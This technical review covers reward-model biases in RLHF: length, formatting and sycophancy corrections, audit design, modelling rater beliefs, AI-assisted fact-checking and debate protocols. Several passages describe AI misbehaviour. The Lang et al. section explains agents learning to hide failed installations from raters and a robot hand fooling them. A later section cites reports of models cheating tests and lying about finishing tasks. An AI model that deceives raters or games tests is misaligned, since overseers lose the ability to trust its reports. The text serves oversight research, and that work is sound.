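| Training | Bold version preferred | List version preferred | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5 |
| Format-biased comparisons deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4 |
| Linear correlation penalised | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7 |
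| Li and colleagues' penalty | 51.2% | 52.0% | 88.7 |

Deletion removed the bias but lowered accuracy on all four parts of RewardBench, by 4 to 8 points. Removing only the artificial pairs shouldn't lower accuracy that much, since they made up about 2% of the data. Perhaps the filter also removed ordinary comparisons in which the better answer happened to use bold text or a list, so the model learned less about quality.

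Reweighting is gentler because it can keep every comparison in the data. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted 74,508 comparisons to train a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. They chose the weights using RM-Bench, a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the incorrect answer does in Hard pairs, and the styles match in Normal pairs.

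The researchers first trained a reward model normally and sampled many slightly altered copies of it. Across the copies, they measured how the loss on each training comparison varied with the loss on each group of benchmark pairs. They used this to estimate roughly how each comparison's weight would affect performance on each group. They then calculated the smallest change in weights that should raise the loss on Easy pairs and lower it on Hard ones, and retrained. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those comparisons they swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

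Accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 14.2 points, from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on Easy pairs fell by 14.0 points, from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The largest fall on Easy pairs, from 96% to 52%, was on harmless requests that a safety-conscious model might wrongly refuse. Wang and colleagues traced most of this fall to 2,112 training comparisons in which raters had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. The procedure had cut the average weight of these comparisons to 0.27 because the preferred answer was longer. When the researchers restored the weights to 1 and retrained, the fall shrank from 44 points to 13, and accuracy on Hard pairs did not drop.

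In those comparisons, length was a good sign because the longer answer was the helpful one. A second version, with separate targets for each type of question, nearly eliminated the fall, but gained only 10.2 points on Hard pairs and lost 4.3 points on another benchmark. Both versions depend on RM-Bench's correct answers as an audited set to identify when style misleads, and both are then evaluated mainly on RM-Bench.

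### Adjusting the finished reward model

A trainer can also leave the reward model's training unchanged and adjust its scores afterwards. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount per character, typically 0.001, so an answer loses one point for every extra 1,000 characters. Another fits a curve that predicts score from length and subtracts the predicted score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) instead changes the activity of neurons inside the model. The method finds neurons whose activity tracks one of five features (length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the question, exclamation marks and bold text) and fixes each at its median value, which changes fewer than 2% of the neurons.

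In one example, a long, nicely formatted answer says that leaves change colour because trees release a special "autumn hormone", while a short answer gives the correct explanation. The reward model FsfairX scored the false answer slightly higher, at −3.03 against −3.05. After the intervention, the true answer scored higher, at −3.06 against −3.13. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench for FsfairX and a smaller model, GRM.

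| Model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM, fixed length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM, length curve | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| GRM, neurons | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 |
| FsfairX, none | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX, fixed length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX, length curve | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
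| FsfairX, neurons | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

Shinoda and colleagues' method avoids the usual trade-off between Easy and Hard pairs, as they stress, but mostly because it changes so little. On FsfairX it slightly lowered accuracy on Hard pairs, where a correction should help most. The length curve made GRM about equally accurate in all three groups, but it overcorrected FsfairX, which became much more accurate on Hard pairs than on Easy ones as its preference for elaborate answers turned into a preference for plain ones.

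The neuron method looked better when the researchers used the reward models to label training data for a language model. A Llama model trained on GRM's labels beat reference answers 47.5% of the time without correction, 50.1% with the neuron method and 40.2% with the fixed length penalty. When the judge adjusted for length, however, the fixed penalty did better, at 44.5% against 41.9% for the neuron method.

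### How optimisation increases agreement with false beliefs

Agreement with the user is harder to correct than length, because its value depends on whether the user is right. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a paper at the ICML conference, work out when training makes a model agree more often with users who are wrong. Let g be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and then rescales. The average of g after training is therefore the old model's average of g·e^(r/β), divided by Z, its average of e^(r/β). Subtracting the old average of g gives

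change in agreement = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is over answers from the model before training. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty's strength, so their formulas look slightly different.) Agreement increases exactly when agreeing answers have the larger average value of e^(r/β). If p is the old rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) for agreeing and correcting answers, the change is

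p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and answers that agree all score 0.5 higher than answers that correct it. Training raises agreement to 29% if β is 1 and to 97% if β is 0.1. Because of the factor p(1 − p), light training has little effect on a model that almost never agreed with the belief beforehand.

When β is large, whether training raises or lowers agreement depends only on which group of answers has the higher average score. When β is smaller, optimisation is stronger, and a few very high scores can determine the direction. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of correcting answers score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average, and if the model starts at 50% agreement, training with β at 2 raises this to 55%. With β at 0.5, agreement falls to 15%, because training now strongly favours the corrections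 that score 3. Rare, very high-scoring agreeing answers would have the opposite effect.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the difference in scores to the raters. Take every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing one into log-odds, and average:

B = average of log[ P(agreeing preferred) / P(correcting preferred) ]

If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters exactly and there is enough data, B equals the difference between the groups' average scores. When β is large, agreement therefore increases exactly when B is positive. In the running example, if the user has said they believe the false claim, raters choose the answer that agrees with them 53.75% of the time, so B is 0.15. If the raters had checked the facts, B would be −1.10.

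A simple majority doesn't determine the sign of this statistic. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and only 1% of the time in the tenth, they choose it 54% of the time overall. Yet the statistic is −0.09, because the one lopsided pair outweighs the other nine. An audit that reports only how often raters choose the agreeing answer could therefore get the direction of the bias wrong. If all the shares lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of two percentage points in the fitted shares could also cancel a statistic of up to 0.22.

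The researchers tested how often real reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a mistaken user. They took questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, and had the user suggest a wrong answer or challenge the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to agree with the user and 64 with instructions to correct the user. They scored all 128 with open reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30 to 40% of prompts.

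Corrections scored higher on most prompts, but on a large minority, agreeing with the user's mistake scored higher. Tone may explain some of these cases. The instructions to agree probably also made the answers warmer and less hedged, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge, and they didn't control for length or sentiment. They also tested small models, so the percentage may not hold for the models that leading developers use.

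They tested the prediction about optimisation with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N grew, the chosen answers endorsed the user's mistake more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the other prompts. This is unsurprising, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, but it shows that scores for answers written to specification can predict which of a model's ordinary answers the reward model will pick. It doesn't test whether raters caused the difference.

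Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour agreement most when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they may share its mistake. This fits the earlier finding that Chatbot Arena's voters, who write their own prompts, strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims, although the datasets being compared differ in other ways too.

### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

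Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest to the ordinary result of RLHF that doesn't agree with a false belief more often than the model did before training. They prove that there is exactly one, and that a trainer can reach it by subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that endorses the belief:

λ = max(0, β·log(m₁ / m₀))

If every agreeing answer scores higher than every correcting one by the same amount, λ is that amount. In the earlier illustration it is 0.5, and agreement stays at 20%. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities among the agreeing answers or among the correcting ones, so the model keeps the other things it has learned from raters. A separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not generalise, so the researchers also derive a version with one λ for all false-belief prompts, set so that agreement doesn't rise on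 average.

This is a weaker goal than recovering the checked preference. For answers A and B, with the user believing B's false claim, a penalty λ of 0.15 makes the scores equal. If the original model was as likely to give B as A, it still is after training. Subtracting the full 1.25 points of error would restore A's lead of 1.10 points. The small penalty stops training from making the problem worse, but the model learns nothing from raters about which answer is true.

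The penalty also needs a detector of agreement, and training can favour agreeing answers that the detector misses. Suppose that, for the earlier model that agrees 20% of the time, the detector recognises nine in ten agreeing answers but misses those that endorse the belief by implication. The missed answers keep their advantage of 0.5 points. With β at 0.1, training multiplies their odds against corrections by 148, and overall agreement rises to 80%, which is lower than the 97% without a penalty but far above the intended 20%. Shapira and colleagues identify this risk and say that implicit endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality. They didn't train a model with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

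### When the user is right

The formula applies only to prompts that state a false belief, so someone has to identify those prompts. That requires knowing the facts, whereas detecting agreement requires only reading the prompt and the answer. A trainer who knows the facts could often correct the comparison directly. The sorting is hard even for the test prompts. One asks for the model's favourite colour and adds that the user thinks the answer is blue, which isn't a false belief.

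Suppose a trainer skips the sorting and penalises agreement everywhere. Truth is worth 1.10 points, as in the running example, and raters add 1.25 points for agreement whether or not the user is right. The table shows how many points the true answer is ahead of the false one.

| Penalty on agreement | User is wrong | User is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | +2.35 |
| 0.15 | 0 | +2.20 |
| 1.25 | +1.10 | +1.10 |
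| 2.50 | +2.35 | −0.15 |
| The formula, applied to each prompt | 0 | 0 |

A penalty of 1.25 gives the correct result in both columns without anyone sorting the prompts, because it removes exactly what raters added by mistake. A penalty twice as large makes the model prefer to contradict users who are right. When the user is right, the formula subtracts the entire 2.35-point lead of agreeing answers, including the 1.10 points for being true, so a model that confirmed a correct belief 60% of the time before training would still do so only 60% of the time afterwards.

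Good but imperfect sorting doesn't fully solve this. Suppose one prompt in ten states a false belief, and a checker correctly classifies 90% of the prompts that do and 90% of those that don't. It would flag 9% of all prompts correctly and another 9% by mistake, so half of the penalised users would be right.

A single penalty of the right size leaves more room for error, but it assumes that the preference for agreement is equally strong in both groups. In published comparisons of raters, that preference varied widely by type of claim and by dataset, so there is little reason to expect it to be equal here. The trainer would need audited comparisons from both groups to set the penalty, and might need two penalties, which would again require sorting the comparisons by group.

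### When the feature has value

The main objection to all these corrections is that the feature may be useful. A longer answer often contains more information, and a list can make instructions easier to follow. Defenders reply that a regression or a pair of rewritten answers can hold the content fixed, so that only the part of the feature that adds no content counts as bias.

The reply is stronger for rewritten pairs than for regressions, which control only for what somebody has measured. When people saw two versions of an answer side by side, they chose the longer one only a third of the time, so most of them didn't value extra words for their own sake. But the two versions didn't always have the same content. In one example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds jogging and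 cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day, and the effect on cortisol. Some readers would want those details. Making an answer vaguer always changes its content, because it replaces specific claims with general ones.

Holding content fixed shows only that length has no value to someone who can judge the content, and a reward model often can't. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that the chosen answer was the longer one in 58% of comparisons in its data. A model that couldn't judge content at all but always picked the longer answer would therefore match raters 58% of the time. If longer answers were also correct that often, removing the length cue without replacing it would leave that model guessing at random.

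Wang and colleagues' reweighting lowered accuracy by 14.0 points where style pointed to the correct answer and raised it by 14.2 points where style pointed away from it, so overall accuracy stays about the same when the two cases are equally common. If the more elaborate answer were correct in 58% of the pairs that differ in style, these results suggest that accuracy on those pairs would fall by roughly 2 points.

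That small loss may still be worth accepting in a reward model used to train a language model. The 58% applies to answers that people and models wrote before anyone optimised against the reward model. Once reinforcement learning starts, the language model can earn a higher score by adding words, headings or agreement without adding information, and elaborate wrong answers become more common. A correction that looks slightly harmful on the original data can then help on the answers the model learns to write. The argument is weaker for a leaderboard that only ranks existing answers, and it doesn't justify a penalty so large that helpful answers score below short refusals.

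## Obtaining evidence of the truth and checking the correction against it

A trainer can't tell from ordinary comparisons how much of raters' preference for length, confidence or agreement to remove, or whether removing it helped. The most direct way to find out is to use an audited set, which is a set of comparisons whose correct answers someone has established more reliably than an ordinary rater could. Each audit costs far more than an ordinary rating, so it matters which comparisons are audited.

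### Choosing what to audit

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a fairly strict way to produce reliable labels. Annotators had to check factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult language models on other points but had to make the decision themselves. For a factual question with one right answer, a label like this can stand in for the checked preference. Where informed people's tastes differ, the audit needs several people who have seen the facts, because one person's choice can't show whether informed support is 75% or 55%.

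To measure the effect of tone, a developer picks pairs in which one answer sounds more confident than the other. Sorting these pairs by whether informed raters prefer the confident or the hedged answer is harder, because nobody knows that preference before the audit. If informed raters prefer the hedged answer in 30% of the pairs, finding 385 such cases takes nearly 1,300 audits.

If the developer instead sorts raters by their recorded choice, which is already in the data, the resulting percentages give the chance that a recorded choice is mistaken. In the running example, 53.75 of 100 raters choose B, the false but confident answer, and 30 of them (56%) do so by mistake. Of the 46.25 who choose A, the true but hedged answer, 1.25 (3%) are mistaken. These percentages differ from the flip rates, which are 40% and 5%, and they would change if informed support for A changed, even if raters were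 just as easily misled. The developer can still recover the flip rates by weighting each group by its share of the data. The 30 mistaken choices of B and the 45 correct choices of A make 75 raters whose checked preference was A, and 30 out of 75 is 40%.

Showing raters the facts after they have chosen is an easy way to learn what they prefer once informed, but people may defend a choice they have already made, which would make the measured flip rate too low. Fresh raters who see the facts first avoid this problem, but they reveal only the total support for each answer, which gives one equation for two unknown flip rates. A second group of pairs with different informed support gives another equation, if the flip rates are the same in both groups. Suppose recorded support for the hedged answer is 46.25% where informed support is 75%, and 10.5% where informed support is 10%. Recorded support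 then rises by 0.55 points for each point of informed support, so the two flip rates add up to 45%. Extending the line to zero informed support gives a rate of 5% for flips toward the hedged answer, which leaves 40% for flips away from it.

The developer should set aside part of the audited set before estimating anything and use it only for testing. Splitting by topic is safer than splitting at random, which could put near-copies of one question in both parts. Labels that influence training also can't provide a clean test. Liu and colleagues used their human-verified labels to choose the best version of the reward model and to find its weak spots, so a good score on those labels would partly reflect that selection. They checked progress on a separate set.

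### How many audits are enough

To estimate a flip rate ε to within a margin m at 95% confidence, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² · ε(1 − ε) / m²

independent comparisons. The number is largest when ε is one half. For a margin of five percentage points, it is then 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or 385 comparisons in each group. A flip rate of 5% would need only 73 for the same margin, but a margin as large as the rate itself isn't much use. Narrowing it to two points takes 457.

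In the running example, if the 40% flip rate is off by five points, the corrected support for A becomes 69% or 83% instead of 75%. A is still preferred, but with the penalty β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A against B by a factor about 2,000 times larger at 83% than at 69%.

Finding out which answer is better takes a much smaller audit than finding out by how much. If the other flip rate is 5%, A wins after correction whenever raters flip against it more than 12.5% of the time. If a small audit finds 16 flips in 40 comparisons, the interval for this rate runs from about 25% to 55%, which is wide but entirely above 12.5%. A developer who only wants to know whether confidence is reversing majorities could start with an audit of this size and audit more comparisons only where the result is unclear.

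### Auditors who share the raters' mistakes

An auditor who believes the same myth as the raters will confirm their mistakes. The table shows the running example with auditors who repeat none, half or all of the raters' mistakes against A and make no other mistakes.

| Mistakes the auditors repeat | Measured flip rate when A is preferred | Measured flip rate when B is preferred | Corrected support for A |
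|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 5% | 75% |
| Half | 25% | 3% | 60% |
| All | 0% | 2% | 45% |

In each row, the correction recovers exactly what the auditors would have chosen. It can't do better than that, however many comparisons they audit.

Independent mistakes by auditors have the opposite effect. Suppose raters flip 5% of the time in both directions, the two answers are equally likely to be right, and auditors independently make mistakes 10% of the time. The audit then finds a disagreement rate of 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14%, almost three times the raters' true error rate. A second audit of the same comparisons would expose these mistakes. A developer can find shared myths by planting comparisons with known answers among the auditors' work, including some in which a popular belief is false.

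Instructing a language model to avoid a bias doesn't make it a safe auditor. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes preferences from Google's model Gemma, which was instructed to follow the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to Gemma's preferences still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The paper also tests a constraint that forbids positive weights on undesirable behaviours. This constraint uses outside knowledge of the direction of the error, but it can't determine how large the weight should be.

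### Estimating noise or training on the audited answers

Audited comparisons are also good training data, so a developer has to decide whether to use them to estimate the noise or to train on them. If the flip rates in the running example were known exactly, one informed choice between A and B would be worth about 4.4 ordinary ones, because the correction divides by 0.55, which magnifies the sampling error in the recorded share. If an informed choice cost fifty times as much as an ordinary one, correcting ordinary choices would be much cheaper.

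The flip rates are only estimates, and collecting more ordinary choices doesn't make them more precise. With 385 audits in each direction, the corrected support for A is accurate to about seven percentage points at best. About 150 informed choices between A and B would measure that support just as precisely without the noise model. The model is worth using only when the same flip rates apply to many other comparisons. If raters err for a different reason on every question, the developer would do better to train on the audited answers.

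Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied a related choice between a few good labels and many poor ones. They priced a correct label at $1 and a label from a small language model at $0.10. They trained a larger model, Llama 3 8B, first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones. The table shows the best mix for each budget, averaged over three question-answering datasets.

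| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Larger models needed fewer good labels. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-4o mini reached 92% after training on ten examples. The model had presumably learned most of the answers already, so the examples only had to show it what the task was. Today's models have learned far more, so direct training on a small audited set looks more attractive than it did in 2024. This approach is less promising where the model hasn't learned the facts. The cheap labels also came from a small model, whose mistakes may not resemble those of people who trust a confident tone.

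Liu and colleagues put nearly all their effort into better labels. They started with 40 million comparisons, used human-verified examples to guide language-model annotators, and kept 26 million. They then trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. On seven benchmarks, their largest model beat every other open reward model they tested. Among reward models based on Gemma 2 27B, every variant with a modified loss scored lower on average than the original. They caution that this may not hold for other models, and the variants weren't designed specifically to correct for biased raters.

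### Crediting feedback to what raters believed

A flip rate measures how often raters err but not why. A developer who knows what raters believed when they chose can sometimes infer what those raters value, even if their beliefs were false.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed this idea for raters who see only part of what an AI agent did. In their example, an agent installs software and the rater reads the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so a failed installation may leave no trace. A rater who sees no message may suppose the agent never tried, and may prefer this log to one with a visible error. Ordinary training then teaches the agent to hide its failures, even though the rater judged sensibly on the available evidence. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They call the opposite problem overjustification, in which an agent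 wastes effort on convincing the rater, for example by filling the log with details nobody wants.

The correction treats a rater's score for a log as an average over the events that might have produced it. Suppose raters value no attempt at 0, a visible failure at −4 and a hidden failure at −6, and think that an empty log means a hidden failure one time in ten. They score the empty log at

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6

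Ordinary training would assign −0.6 to a hidden failure, which makes it look much better than a visible one. A trainer who knows the raters' beliefs, and has learned from other comparisons that making no attempt is worth 0, can divide −0.6 by 0.1 to recover the true value of −6.

Without those other comparisons, many pairs of values would fit. In the original example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so raters' choices can't determine a separate value for each case. Some reward functions that fit every choice would still favour hiding errors. Lang and colleagues tried the method in four small simulations in which ordinary training never produced the best behaviour. Accounting for raters' beliefs produced it in three, but in one of those the choices didn't fully determine the reward, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

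Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make the approach more practical by describing beliefs in terms of features, since nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events. They cite an experiment in which a simulated robot hand hovered between the camera and a ball, and raters approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. The trainer should credit that approval to grasping, the behaviour the raters believed they saw.

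Suppose that truth is worth 1.10 points and tone nothing, and that ordinary raters think answer A is 40% likely to be true and answer B 54%. They will favour B by 1.10 × 0.14, or about 0.15 points, and A will get 46% of the votes, as in the running example. A trainer who has measured those beliefs can divide the gap in points by 0.14, the difference between the two probabilities, to find that truth is worth 1.10 points. Since A is true and B is false, A should lead by 1.10 points.

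Asking raters how likely each answer is to be true therefore helps to distinguish taste from error. If they only liked B's tone, they would report that A was true and still choose B. But raters may report beliefs to justify a choice they have already made, and Wu's participants readily defended answers they had rejected. Beliefs also shift with instructions, so those measured under one set of instructions may not explain choices made under another. In a human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), priming people about an agent's capabilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred.

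### When a rough model of beliefs is enough

To infer the reward this way, the trainer must know which features raters care about and how strongly they believed each was present. To use the result, the trainer must also know which features an answer really has. In the running example, learning that raters value truth doesn't help until somebody establishes that A is true.

Raters must also notice each kind of problem at least sometimes. Lang and Forré imagine a reviewer who judges four programs and misses a security flaw in one of them. The feedback then contains no information about how bad such a flaw is, and a reward function that favours security flaws would fit it perfectly. If the reviewer judges a fifth program and spots its security flaw, the trainer can work out the value of avoiding such flaws and apply it to the program where the reviewer missed one, provided the trainer knows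 that the reviewer missed it.

Lang and colleagues prove that if raters' choices fully determine the reward, a sufficiently small error in the model of raters' beliefs causes only a proportionally small error in the inferred reward, though the multiplier can be large. In the software example, a trainer who thinks raters suspect a hidden failure two times in ten, when the real figure is one in ten, would infer a value of −3 instead of −6. Values are easier to infer from cases where raters hold firm beliefs than from cases where a large loss depends on a faint suspicion.

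Lang and Forré also show that the trainer can use a broader model instead of the raters' own list of features. The broader model must be able to represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and the feedback must still leave only one possible reward. They suggest using the internal activity of a capable language model as the broader list of features. A second version of that model, either prompted to think like a typical rater or taken from earlier in training, would imitate what raters believe. The trainer would fit the reward to the imitated beliefs, then apply it to the capable model's representation of each answer.

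This could be useful if the capable model recognises false answers that raters miss. But it works only if the imitation makes the same mistakes as real raters, which Lang and Forré call the most speculative part of their proposal and haven't tested. An audit could help by showing whether the imitation misjudges the same answers.

### Giving raters AI assistance

A developer can also try to prevent mistakes by helping raters while they work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. More careful human raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as a measure of confidence.

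The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters and 80.6% for a majority of them. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using the human verdict on those sentences and the AI verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing the human raters the AI's search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%.

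Part of that last gain may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could join again. In a fairer test, which compared separate groups of raters at the same time, the evidence raised individual accuracy on the 280 hard sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the combined figures are probably slightly too high.

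Giving raters more help did not always make them more accurate. When they saw the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as the evidence, they were right about 85% of the time if the verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% without help. If the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help. The evidence alone raised accuracy to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was correct and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Showing one argument for each verdict, a simple form of debate, neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because raters ignored the long text.

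The value of assistance also changed over time. In a later round, unassisted individual raters averaged 82.7% on the full set. On the hard sentences, the evidence no longer helped, and showing raters the reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them significantly worse. A developer therefore can't test a form of assistance once and assume it will keep working.

Even 91.3% accuracy is rather low for building an audited set. If raters' true flip rate were 5%, independent mistakes by auditors this accurate would make it appear to be 13%. Combining people with an AI checker also misses the cases where the AI is confidently wrong, because no person looks at them. Jain and colleagues expect reliable labels to become harder to collect as models improve, and note that some subjects, such as moral reasoning, may already lack a good source of them.

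### Debate that tolerates some wrong answers

Debate is another way to help human judges. Two AI systems argue for and against a claim, breaking their disagreement into smaller questions until a person can answer one. A person who is systematically wrong about some of those questions can pick the wrong side. In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute proposed a form of debate that would work as long as people are wrong on only a small fraction of questions, even if nobody knows which ones.

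Suppose the limit is 1%. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may choose a rule that rejects up to 1% of questions, and whenever the debate reaches one of those, he can replace the human answer with his own. Alice can win only if some argument for her claim survives every set of errors of that size. If her case depends on one unusual question, Bob will reject that question and win.

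Because a complete list of rejected questions would be far too long to write down, the proposal saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asks Cliff whether to reject each question as it comes up. Sampling can show whether Cliff stays within the limit. If he rejects none of 300 randomly chosen questions, for example, his rejection rate is probably below 1%.

That check measures how often Cliff rejects questions, not how often people are wrong about them. The result also depends on where the questions come from. Suppose people are wrong only about one type of question, which makes up 0.1% of those they normally face. If trained debaters learn to steer 30% of debates towards that type, human errors will decide many debates. The researchers point out this danger themselves.

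One critic objected that nobody can measure the error rate by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. The reply was that teams of experts with more time can sometimes give more accurate answers, providing some evidence about the rate. Otherwise, developers could raise the assumed rate until debate stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. This second option "isn't amazing", even according to the reply. It gives as much protection as possible while keeping debate useful, but doesn't show that this is enough. The first option amounts to an audit, because it requires experts to know answers that ordinary judges don't.

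The same critic worried that Bob could defeat almost any specialised claim, because the questions relevant to it are a tiny fraction of all questions. The worry seems right for claims with only one line of support. Rejecting true claims is safer than accepting false ones, but if the method did so often, it would be of little use on the hard questions where it is needed.

### Research judgements that nobody can audit

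The hardest case is a task on which experts are systematically wrong and nobody knows the answer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that AI safety research contains many such tasks. A researcher might have to judge whether an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model is evidence about a much more capable one. Nobody should run the direct test, which is to deploy the capable model where it could do serious harm. Physicists eventually abandoned the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, after experiments produced evidence against it. Safety researchers may not get such evidence until a dangerous model is already in use.

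Combining evidence is just as hard to check. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false and would make them all wrong if it were, the chance is at least 5%. Each paper could pass a careful review even if the overall conclusion were stated with far too much confidence.

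Training on human approval makes the remaining errors harder to find, because it favours the mistakes that reviewers miss. An error rate measured on human-written research may therefore be misleading when applied to AI-written research. Language models already make visible errors on difficult tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing in 29% of samples. People caught these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, but an unjustified judgement about what an experiment means is much harder to catch.

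Many researchers hope that training on tasks people can check will carry over to tasks they can't, and there is some evidence for this. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study in which language models trained on easy science questions generalised to hard ones, and Mallen and Belrose found that a few correct labels brought out much of the knowledge already in larger models. But the researchers in these studies had the answers to the hard questions, so they could check whether the training had worked. Bowkis and colleagues stress that nobody can check this on a task people can't evaluate. They also reject the argument that models' good writing shows generalisation to subjective tasks, because people judge writing fairly well and can train models on it directly.

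Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that raising RewardBench scores from about 80 to over 90 did not consistently improve scores on seven newer benchmarks. If progress doesn't reliably carry over from one set of checkable comparisons to another, a developer needs strong evidence before assuming it carries over to uncheckable ones.

The best available experiments use stand-in tasks. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge but laypeople can't, and completed research projects whose results appeared after a model's training data ended. For example, a developer could correct laypeople's choices about contract law and compare the result with lawyers' answers. Success would show that a correction can work where one group is systematically wrong, but it would be weaker evidence about tasks where the lawyers are wrong too.

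### Testing a correction

A developer should test a correction on the held-out part of the audited set, scoring the corrected model separately on pairs where each feature favors the right answer and pairs where it favors the wrong one. An overall score can hide the error that the correction was meant to remove. If the more confident answer is right in 80% of test pairs, a reward model that always prefers the confident answer scores 80% overall but is wrong on every pair where tone misleads. Where informed people disagree, the developer should also compare the model's predicted support for each answer with the actual support among those people. A model that predicts 99% support for an answer when informed support is 75% ranks the answers correctly but will distort later training.

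The developer should include comparisons that raters judged reliably in the check, because a good correction leaves those results roughly unchanged. The developer can use the same audited answers to test whether the correction beats simpler options, such as training directly on the part of the audited set used to estimate the noise.

Language-model judges are a poor substitute for audited answers when they share the bias being corrected. The judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured agreeable answers, so they would rate a correction as worse if it successfully made answers less agreeable. Ordinary human votes have the same weakness where people share a false belief, and so does a held-out sample of the original comparisons.

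The test also has to apply more optimization pressure than the training comparisons did. A simple way to do this is to repeat the best-of-N sampling that Shapira and colleagues used to study agreement, and audit the selected answers as N grows. Suppose 2% of answers contain a confident falsehood that the reward model always ranks first. Such an answer is selected 2% of the time with one answer per prompt, 28% with 16, and 99% with 256. A test on ordinary answers could easily miss this. The developer should also audit answers from the fully trained model, since reinforcement learning can lead it to falsehoods that the original model almost never wrote.

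Finally, the developer should repeat the correction with different flip rates, because the audit only estimates them. The table shows the corrected support for A in the running example, where A's recorded share is 46.25%.

| Assumed flip rate when A is preferred | 0% when B is preferred | 5% when B is preferred | 10% when B is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 49% | 45% |
| 30% | 66% | 63% | 60% |
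| 40% | 77% | 75% | 73% |
| 50% | 93% | 92% | 91% |

A leads in each of the last three rows, so a developer whose audit puts the first rate between 30% and 50% can be fairly confident that A is ahead, but not about the size of the lead. Rates that are too high can give impossible results. For example, rates of 55% and 5% would give a corrected support of 103%, so the recorded choices rule out that combination, but they can't rule out rates that are too low.
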